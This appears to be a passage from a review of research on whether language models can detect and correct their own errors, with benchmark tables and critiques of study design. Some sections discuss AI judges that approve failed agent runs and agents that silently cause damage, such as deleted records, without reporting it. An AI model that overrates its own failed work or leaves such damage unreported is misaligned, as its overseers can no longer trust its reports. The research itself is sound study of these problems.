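Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution and then judge it in a separate call. The procedure stopped if GPT-4 approved the solution. Otherwise, its critique and all earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers compared this loop with one in which the judge was a sound checker, a program that never errs on these problems. They also tested a version without criticism, in which GPT-4 received the original question repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

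| Problem set | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker replies only right or wrong | Up to 15 fresh attempts, sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers, results fell in three of the four sets, though by only two problems in the Game of 24. With the sound checker, they rose in all four, and most of the gain remained when GPT-4 received no criticism. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the improvement came mainly from having many guesses and a reliable judge. In their Blocksworld results, however, the number of solved problems rose from 60 to 87 when the checker named the first faulty move instead of only rejecting the plan.

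When GPT-4 judged solutions to graph-colouring problems, it rejected 96% of the correct ones and 93% of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts carried practically no information about which were correct. It was still right in 72% of cases, because most of the solutions were wrong and it rejected nearly everything. In Blocksworld, it rejected 81% of the faulty plans and only 15% of the valid ones, and this was the only problem set in which checking its own answers helped.

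The prompts contained all the information GPT-4 needed to do better, including the numbers in the puzzle and the links in the graph. When critiquing colourings, it still cited links that did not exist and misreported the colours of points. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it as wrong.

The survey reviewed work up to May 2024 and concluded that no study had shown prompted self-correction to succeed under fair conditions in general tasks. It identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could usually revise well with reliable feedback but could not produce it for their own answers. The survey made an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than solving, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. It also counted the Game of 24 as easy to verify and expected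 self-correction to work there. But GPT-4 gained nothing from self-correction on that game, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

### Neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that random sampling and the instruction to "find problems", which suggests that there are some, had caused many of the losses that Huang and colleagues reported.

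In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked a multiple-choice question about where to find a snake in tall grass, and it correctly chose a field. When told to find problems with this answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When prompted instead to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept its original choice.

Liu and colleagues compared three sets of prompts at zero temperature, a setting that makes a model always choose the most likely next word. The first set used Huang and colleagues' wording, the second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third was neutral, avoiding both words. GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) had an average accuracy of 89.1% across six benchmarks before revising its answers. This fell to 80.5% with the first set and 86.7% with the second, and rose to 89.7% with the third. Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024)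 started at 73.8% and ended at 62.1%, 71.8% and 74.8%, respectively. GPT-3.5 (January 2024) and Mistral 7B (December 2023) also gained about one percentage point with the neutral prompts.

The argument about temperature concerns the moment when the model decides whether to keep its answer. Suppose it would say "keep" with probability *α* at a temperature of 1. At temperature *T*, the probability becomes

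P(keep) = *α*^(1/*T*) / (*α*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*T*)).

With *α* = 0.7, the model drops its answer in 30% of cases at a temperature of 1 and in about 16% at 0.5, and the rate falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero. Randomness can only worsen the decisions of a model that leans towards the right one, but setting the temperature to zero doesn't help a model that leans towards the wrong one. In the experiments, a higher temperature hurt GPT-3.5's revisions and made little difference to GPT-4 Turbo's.

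Temperature cannot account for all of the earlier losses, because Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero. The wording of the prompts explains more. Huang and colleagues had also tried a milder instruction, to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why. With that instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's score on GSM8K was half a point lower after two rounds than at the start. Liu and colleagues tested the same version of the model on the same benchmark with neutral prompts and found a gain of half a point. These results are close, despite the two papers' opposing titles. Careful wording prevented most of the losses but did little to improve scores.

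Some of that improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than from detecting errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer CommonSenseQA questions without explaining its answers, its accuracy was 75.35%. Accuracy rose to 75.92% when the model then reasoned before judging its answer. It also scored 75.92% on the first attempt when it was allowed to reason from the start.

The paper's largest gains also call for caution. Qwen 2.5 14B, from September 2024, improved from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family got 85.2% on its first attempt. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at school maths, so something else, perhaps the format of its answers, may have lowered its initial score. Liu and colleagues gave no error bars and did not compare revision with a majority vote.

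### Newer models, task by task

The models in these experiments are now old. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested more recent ones: DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025), Mistral Large (December 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (early 2026). Google withdrew the Gemini 3 Pro preview partway through the tests, so Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) replaced it on the remaining benchmarks. All the models ran at temperature zero.

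The clearest gains came in Boolean satisfiability. The model receives a formula made of many short clauses, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. All five models improved significantly, and on average revision removed about two thirds of their errors. Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%.

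Results were more mixed on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions in many subjects. The study reports how many answers changed in each direction, which is enough to calculate *f*, *b* and the break-even value of *b*.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed (*f*) | Right answers broken (*b*) | Break-even *b* | Accuracy after |
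|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 24% | 93.6% |
| Satisfiability, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 94% | 65.0% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice), Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 36% | 34.5% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (multiple choice), Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 5% | 85.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 31% | 35.4% |
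| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | over 100% | 20.0% |

A rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily show that a model can recognise its mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek abandoned 63% of its right answers and still gained 6.5 points, because it had so few right answers to lose. Even if it had lost all of them, it would have ended at 15%, above its starting point. This looks more like guessing again than recognising mistakes. On satisfiability problems, DeepSeek fixed 68% of its wrong answers and lost fewer than 1% of its right ones, which does suggest that it could tell the two apart.

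Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same contrast between tasks. It changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones on satisfiability problems, but it did so with more than a third of them on the multiple-choice reasoning tasks. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, it changed its clue in 99% of turns, and its score fell.

To see which tasks benefit from revision, the study had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard by how much reasoning they require and how easily one can check an answer. Tasks rated higher on either scale tended to gain more, with rank correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking. Time arithmetic gained almost 13 points on average, while film recommendations lost 4. One exception was logic-grid puzzles, which gained the most, 16 points, despite being rated fairly hard to check.

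Here too, the baseline may make revision look more effective than it is. In the open-answer part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt told the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine", and the critique prompt then let it analyse the answer at length. For satisfiability, the revision prompt spelled out a clause-by-clause check that the first prompt lacked. The researchers made sure that revision prompts contained no new facts about the task, but a model can still benefit from being told to work more slowly. They also did not compare revision with sampling several answers using the same amount of compute.

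Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the study, gained between one and two points on each part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and its gain on the multiple-choice part was not statistically significant. It had fewer errors to fix than the other models, and may already have corrected some while reasoning towards its first answer. Experiments with the strongest models of late 2026 could give different results. But a model that is already 97% accurate can gain at most three points from revision, and if it fixes a fifth of its errors, it raises its accuracy only if it changes fewer than about one in 160 of its right answers to wrong ones.

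### An open-ended task

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave models a task with many possible answers and a few firm rules, unlike most benchmarks, which ask for one correct answer. The models had to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People tend to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The new questions had to work the same way without copying ones already in the test.

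Weatherhead and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, and seven models from 2025: GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek Reasoner. Each model wrote four questions in each of eight sessions. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any judge found that it broke a rule. The model that wrote the question then had to explain each failure, write advice for itself and try again with that advice in the prompt.

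The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. The judges' verdicts determined which questions the model had to replace, so this was not purely intrinsic self-correction. Questions that had passed stayed in the total, which made *b* zero by design, as with oracle labels. The gain corresponds to fixing about 27% of the failed questions.

Even with that help, 85% of the failed second attempts broke the same kind of rule as the first. If the faults had occurred at random in the proportions observed for each task, about 75% would have done so. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and falsely stated that the riddle was not part of the test. On its second attempt, it chose the same riddle and gave the same justification.

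Models that tried again without writing themselves advice did about as well as they did with two of the three kinds of advice. With the third kind, an explanation of the failure, they did somewhat better on average. Models marketed for their reasoning ability improved no more than the others. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from having another attempt. The results are also somewhat uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with human raters, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

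### From answers to actions

None of these experiments gave the model tool results to reread. An agent that has tool results can sometimes find an error by comparing two passages, without repeating the reasoning that caused it. Poor self-correction on maths problems could therefore understate how much an agent gains from rereading.

Good self-correction on satisfiability problems could overstate how well agents can correct themselves without new observations. The prompt lists every clause that a solution has to satisfy, so the model can check its answer completely. An agent that typed `>` instead of `<` in a deletion statement can make a similar check, because its transcript contains both the instruction and the statement. But if a deletion silently removed forty invoices, the transcript has no record of the loss for the agent to find.

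Among these benchmarks, the closest parallel to unrecorded damage is HotpotQA, where the models had to answer from memory because the text omitted the facts that decide the answer. However, a model may have learned those facts in training, whereas it can't have learned in training what its own command just did to a company's database.

The break-even value also becomes much stricter if damage is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of an agent's runs do collateral damage, and that a review leads the agent to repair a fifth of these. If an unnecessary repair is as harmful as the damage itself, the review breaks even at

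*b* = 0.20 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.002,

or one spoiled run in about 500. An unnecessary repair might be to restore customers whom the user wanted deleted. The limit is looser if the damage is worse than a mistaken repair, and an agent can largely avoid the problem by reporting its suspicion to the user before it changes anything else. Most of these experiments say little about that option, because they score the revised answer and not the warning. Stechly and colleagues did score GPT-4's verdicts separately, and a warning based on them would have been useful in Blocksworld but worthless in graph colouring.

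In these experiments, a model can also undo an error by writing a different answer, such as replacing $18 with $24. An agent that deleted the wrong customer records can't restore them by correcting its report.

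## Experiments on why models miss their own errors

In the maths and logic tests, models often missed errors even though they had all the information they needed, and those tests don't show why. A model that leaves a wrong sum uncorrected may be unable to do the sum, or it may be able to but never recheck it. The first problem requires a more capable model, whereas a different prompt or some extra training might be enough to fix the second.

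### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses a test designed to distinguish between these explanations. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the model. An experimenter who controls the markers can insert a sentence the model never wrote and mark it as the model's own.

Tsui started with a question and a wrong answer, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and "The answer is 3." In the internal condition, the wrong answer began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the external condition, the same words ended the user's message, and the model began a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the answer to 2 in the external condition but ended its reply without a correction in the internal condition.

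The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in own reply) / P(correct | error in user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well whether the error is in the user's message or in its own reply, and a blind spot of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, reached the right answer to 97.4% of school maths problems when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot on these problems was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 0.33.

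The benchmark has three sets of questions. The first contains 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or give the larger number instead of the smaller. The second contains 1,313 school maths problems. For each, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into a correct solution and carried it through to a wrong answer. The third contains 448 more complex maths problems with real mistakes by language models.

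Tsui tested 14 open models at temperature zero. None was running as a reasoning model, one trained to reason at length in writing before it answers. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

| Questions | Error in own reply | Same error in user's message | Error in own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
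| More complex maths | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3 32B recovered from 0.4%.

In many of these cases, then, the models could have given the right answer, but it is less clear what stopped them. A model can end its reply after a complete answer, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes the apparent author and the position of the error at the same time, and claims only that the conversational role matters. A model also scores as correct if it ignores the wrong solution and solves the problem afresh. The test may therefore measure whether a model returns to the question more than whether it spots the mistake.

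Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so these results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. As the break-even calculation showed, abandoning a fairly small share of right answers can cancel the benefit.

### Errors that the models made themselves

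Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. When a model received its own error in a user's message, it reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

The blind spot formula doesn't help here, because Tsui selected errors that the model had failed to correct, so the internal score is zero by construction. Tsui treats the result as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the ability to catch. That reading needs some care, since a model can also get a problem right by trying it again. In the other 90% or so of cases, the model may have lacked the ability, or the new presentation may not have elicited it.

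The headline figure of 64.5% therefore doesn't estimate how many of a model's real errors a better prompt would correct, as Tsui also points out. An inserted error is often one that the model would not have made, so the model is unusually likely to be able to correct it. These small models, at least, failed to correct most of their own errors even when those errors appeared in the user's message.

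### Training data as an explanation

Tsui suspects that models seldom recheck their answers because their training examples seldom show anyone doing so. To test this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm" in datasets that developers use to turn a basic language model into an assistant. In five ordinary datasets, the median example had none. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Those texts are far longer, and "but" doesn't always introduce a correction, so the counts probably exaggerate the difference.

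The better evidence comes from training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning texts, which Tsui did in a separate experiment. Although over 98% of the texts came from non-mathematical sources, the model's blind spot on the three sets of questions fell by 76% on average. On school maths, the share of errors in its own replies that it recovered from rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Part of the fall in the blind spot occurred because the model became worse at correcting errors in the user's message, with its rate on these problems dropping from 65.2% to 55.6%.

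This supports the claim that such texts can teach a model to recheck, but it is weaker evidence that their absence caused the blind spot, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Reasoning texts also differ from ordinary training examples in more than their corrections. A further control suggested that the corrections accounted for much of the improvement, though the remaining text still contained some trial and error.

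Tsui also changed the untrained model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Tsui measured the average difference in these numbers between the two conditions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply. Llama 3.1 8B then recovered from 25.8% of errors on school maths, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The model's representation of who is speaking therefore affects whether it corrects an error, although it explains only part of the gap. Adding "Wait" barely changed this representation, so it must work mostly in some other way.

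### Reviewing code in a new conversation

Agents often review their work in the same conversation in which they did it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how this affects models' ratings of their own code. The models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated each fix for correctness. The projects' tests showed which fixes worked.

Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well ratings separate working fixes from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

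GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 0.99 at rating its own fixes when each appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. It scored 0.92 when the request for a rating followed the fix in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Its score fell mainly because it rated failing fixes too highly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's fixes in both formats where GPT-5 did worse, so the formats alone don't explain the drop.

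In a related test with insecure code, explicitly telling a model that it had written the code changed its average ratings by no more than about half a point out of ten. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help either. Starting a new conversation seems simpler, and an agent's developer can do this by passing the transcript to a fresh copy of the model. However, these experiments used single pieces of code, and the effect on long transcripts could be larger or smaller.

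### Judges that approve failed runs

Models can be lenient reviewers even in a fresh conversation. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge about 1,300 runs by agents that used simulated websites or ordinary desktop programs. The web agent had succeeded in 47% of its tasks and the desktop agent in 22%. The judges received the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, then labelled each run a success, a partial success or a failure. Partial successes counted as failures. Scripts with access to the underlying state supplied the reference verdicts.

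Depending on the model, the judges recognised 80% to 96% of the successful runs but only 34% to 78% of the failed ones. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve failed runs agreement bias. In one example, the user wanted to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for it, opened the first result and put it in the cart. The judge approved, although the agent had neither sorted the results by price nor completed the purchase.

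Asking the judge several times did not help. On failed web runs, one judge gave the right verdict in only 48% of samples, and a majority vote can't correct a judge whose most common verdict is wrong.

In self-grounded verification, the proposed remedy, the judge first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down criteria for good performance. It then receives the whole run along with those criteria and gives a verdict. Judges did worse when they wrote the criteria and the verdict in a single step, because they tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done.

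The next table shows the results for six of the judges. The gap is the share of failed runs that a judge caught minus the share of successful runs that it wrongly rejected, in percentage points.

| Judge | Failed runs caught, before and after | Successful runs rejected, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 4% → 10% | 30 → 41 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 4% → 8% | 36 → 57 |
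| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% → 54% | 8% → 11% | 36 → 43 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 53% → 71% | 8% → 9% | 45 → 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 6% → 12% | 49 → 64 |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 14% → 15% | 64 → 72 |

With the criteria, the gap grew for all six judges, although they saw no more of the run than before. Simply making the judges more inclined to reject runs would not necessarily have widened the gap, so the record must have contained evidence that they had failed to use.

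Some of the new rejections are also defensible. If an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, the scripts count this as a success, but a judge that has listed "compare prices" as a criterion may reject it.

Even with criteria, GPT-5 missed 13% of the failed runs. Andrade and colleagues attribute many of the remaining mistakes to difficulty combining what the images show with the text. But the scripts could also check things that no screenshot showed, and the experiment doesn't establish how many failures the judges had no way to see.

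Better verdicts also helped agents while they worked. When a judge could send the web agent back to continue an unfinished task, the agent's success rate rose from 45% to 46% if the judge had no criteria and to 54% if it did. With criteria, the agent used 2.2 times as much text as usual. The gain also includes the effect of whatever the agent saw after it resumed, so it can't be attributed to rereading alone.

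### Training models to revise

Other researchers have tried to train models to correct their own errors. SCoRe, a 2024 method by Kumar and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the behaviour that earns rewards. According to *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Kumar and colleagues had found two faults in the simpler approach of training on example corrections. Some models learned to fix the errors in the examples but not their own. Others learned to give a good first answer and then hardly revised it, which is easy to mistake for successful self-correction if one looks only at final accuracy.

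Reinforcement learning does not guarantee correction either. The Korean study applied it to models that reasoned poorly in Korean and then gave them their own failed solutions to maths problems, but the models did not learn to correct these solutions. Rewarding only the final answer also gives a model little practice in correction. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) points out that attempts that go from a wrong answer to a right one are very rare during training. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that maths models trained with two common forms of reinforcement learning still had limited ability to fix wrong intermediate answers. They often did better when training assigned credit to separate segments of the reasoning.

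### What reasoning models do after a first answer

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, and their working often includes remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check." In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often such checks change anything. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every point where the working reached a possible answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

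Over 90% of the passages between consecutive candidate answers left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful these checks are, because most first answers were right and needed no correction. Qwen3 8B was 80.9% accurate when Kang and colleagues had a program stop it at what appeared to be its first answer, and 84.7% accurate when it continued. Continuing therefore fixed, on balance, about a fifth of the wrong answers. This gain is modest, but earlier models lost a lot of accuracy when told to find problems in their answers.

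*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checking after the first answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and those five had been wrong only in their format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) also attributes most apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters to formatting. A score can therefore improve because a model rewrote the same answer in a form that the grading program accepted.

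Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reasoning texts. They trained two small models on solutions cut off after anywhere from one to six answers. Models trained on the longest versions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 points of that gain came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but raised the contribution of later checks by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

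In another test, they varied the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction from none to all. The probability that a wrong answer is followed by a right one stayed at around 5% for one model and 4% for the other. This seems to conflict with Tsui's explanation, under which training on more examples of correction should lead to more of it. But even the solutions without a successful correction contained plenty of checking, and Tsui compared a model trained on reasoning texts with one that wasn't. Both results could be right if models learn from such texts to recheck their answers but don't get better at recognising their errors.

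### Corrections made during the reasoning

Counting only the changes a model makes after its first answer misses the corrections it makes before reaching that answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 1,260 solutions and arguments from five models into steps and used language models to label how the steps relate. The reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per text and final answers about 6 times.

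When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the replacements. Only 5% of the original steps contributed to a correct final answer, while 20% of the replacements did. So these corrections usually helped, although many of the replaced steps were already valid.

Models' comments on their own steps also gave some indication of whether those steps were correct. In maths and science, 78% of the steps they commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66% of those where they expressed uncertainty and 46% of those where they expressed doubt or disagreement. The comments could help a reviewer choose which steps to check, but they are far from reliable, since more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong.

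*Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly finds that "wait" tends to reopen the reasoning when it comes before the model has settled on an answer, and mostly introduces a double-check or summary afterwards. This may be why inserting the word mechanically has limits. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) transferred much of the benefit of reinforcement learning by replacing a small number of the untrained model's words with the trained model's choices. Adding more words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not have the same effect. Tsui's "Wait" always followed an error, whereas a rule that inserts it without regard to where the errors are will often interrupt sound reasoning.

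Two studies from November 2026 suggest that noticing and repairing an error both remain difficult. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* tested four open models of up to 14 billion parameters and concluded that their main weakness was failing to notice errors as they reasoned. But even when shown where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. *Steepest Paths First* changed a single digit in partly finished solutions and found that reinforcement learning made a model better at reaching the right answer despite the change. Most of this work uses open models that are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so its error rates may well be too high for the newest systems.

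### Errors that a better review can recover

An agent's transcript can show an error more plainly than a page of mathematical reasoning, for example when a tool call fails. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) collected 191 unfinished transcripts that included a failed tool call and had two versions of a model choose the next action. The original model corrected the call in 27.2% of cases and the version trained with reinforcement learning in 41.4%, so the trained model still left more than half of the failures uncorrected at the next step. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool did not support instead of repeating the mistake.

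The reversed comparison sign in the customer database example is an error of this recoverable kind. A reviewer could open a new conversation and write down which customers the agent should delete before reading the statement the agent ran. That reviewer should be more likely to notice that the statement selects the wrong customers than an agent that only rereads its own work.

The reviewer can't detect the lost invoices from a transcript that contains no trace of them, even with written criteria or better training. Training could, however, teach it to query the database before reporting that nothing else has changed.

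## Experiments with reflection that consults the environment

Since 2023, researchers have built several methods in which a model acts, receives external feedback and then reflects on it. Any of these steps could be responsible for a higher final score, so the most useful experiments remove the feedback, keep the reflection and measure how much the score changes.

### Reflexion: try, reflect, try again

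*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method of this kind. A language model, the actor, attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a model reads the transcript and the score and writes a reflection on what went wrong. The reflection goes into a memory that usually holds one to three reflections, and the actor reads this memory before starting the task over.

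One of the test environments was ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. In a published example, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The game lists both on desk 1. The agent takes the mug, goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, and tries to use one there. In its reflection, it writes that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp is on desk 1. The next attempt succeeds. The lamp's position was already in the first transcript, so once the agent knew it had failed, it could find its mistake by rereading.

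The verdict came from a different source in each kind of task. For HotpotQA questions, a program compared each answer with the answer key, which makes the verdict an oracle label, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. ALFWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues added a rule that the agent should reflect if it kept getting the same response to the same action or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, it completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds. For programming problems, the model wrote up to six tests, and the computer ran them. Running a test shows what the program does, but the expected result is still the model's guess.

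The programming experiments included an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. GPT-4 worked on 50 difficult problems in the programming language Rust.

| Procedure | Problems solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 30 |
| Written reflection, no tests | 26 |
| Tests, no written reflection | 30 |
| Tests and written reflection | 34 |

Without tests, according to Shinn and colleagues, the agent couldn't tell when its program already worked, so it kept making harmful edits. Tests without reflection didn't help either. The agent improved only when it had both, although each difference is only four problems and could partly be chance.

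The quality of the tests also mattered, because Reflexion stops looking for errors once a program passes them, even if the program is wrong. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised the success rate from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the success rate fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

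### CRITIC: criticism with and without tools

Reflexion's evaluator judges a whole attempt, whereas *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had the model check its answer with a tool and include the tool's output in its critique. The tool was Google search for factual questions and an interpreter that ran the model's Python program for maths problems. In a third task, the model had to continue a text without becoming offensive, and Google's Perspective service scored the continuation for toxicity. The model then revised its answer, for up to three or four rounds. In the main experiments on questions and maths, it had no answer key for deciding when to stop.

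The ablation kept the critique but removed the tool, so the model had to make up the search evidence, criticise its program without seeing the output, or score the toxicity itself. The table shows results that Gou and colleagues collected in early 2023 from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the older text-davinci-003. The question-answering score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over three benchmarks. TabMWP contains maths problems about tables. The toxicity figure is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was probably toxic, so lower is better.

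| Task | Model | First answer | Revised with tool | Revised without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| Factual questions | text-davinci-003 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| GSM8K maths | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| GSM8K maths | text-davinci-003 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| TabMWP maths | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| TabMWP maths | text-davinci-003 | 64.6 | 87.6 | 84.9 |
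| Toxicity | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2 | 4.0 | 22.3 |
| Toxicity | text-davinci-003 | 21.0 | 4.5 | 22.7 |

Searching made a clear difference on factual questions, where the model may not know the answer. In maths, most of the larger gains remained without the interpreter. These problems need no outside facts, so the interpreter mainly saves the model from working out what its program does. Running the program also doesn't show whether the resulting number answers the question.

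On GSM8K, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 363 wrong programs, of which 281 had a reasoning error that produced neither an error message nor an unreasonable result. Revision fixed 27% of these 281, compared with 57% of the programs that had produced an unreasonable result, such as a negative number where none was possible. It also broke 4.3% of the programs that had been right. By the break-even formula, it could have broken about 12% before accuracy fell, so the revisions were clearly worthwhile here.

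The toxicity result is the most dramatic but the least informative, because Perspective supplied the feedback, determined when the model could stop and graded the final text. This comes close to giving the model an oracle label.

A model still has to interpret the evidence a tool returns. In one published success case, the question was which writer of the film *Evolution* also co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The model first answered David Diamond. Its searches then indicated that Diamond and David Weissman had both worked on both films, which supported either answer equally. The model changed its answer to Weissman, which matched the answer key.

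### DeepPresenter: looking at the finished slide

*DeepPresenter* (Zheng, Mo et al., 2026) describes a more recent method, in which the agent looks at what it has made. The system researches a topic and produces a slide presentation. The agent writes each slide in HTML, the code used for web pages, but the user sees an image. An inspection tool turns the code into that image and shows it to the agent, which can then notice overlapping boxes, text running off the page or pale letters on a pale background.

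Many of these faults are inferable, in the sense used for damage, because the code largely determines the picture. But a model that only reads the code has to work out the position of every box, which a browser does far more reliably. Other faults depend on something outside the code. For example, a slide may refer to an image file, and the model has to look in the folder to find out whether the file exists.

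Zheng and colleagues compared the system with and without the inspection tool on 128 presentation tasks. The overall score, out of 5, is the average of three scores: one for meeting the user's requirements on length, language and slide format, one for content, and one for appearance. A program checked the requirements, and GPT-5 scored the content and appearance.

| System | Requirements | Content | Visual style | Overall |
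|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with inspection | 4.70 | 4.25 | 4.37 | 4.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without | 4.52 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.32 |
| DeepPresenter-9B, with inspection | 4.77 | 3.52 | 4.29 | 4.19 |
| DeepPresenter-9B, without | 4.21 | 3.23 | 4.01 | 3.82 |

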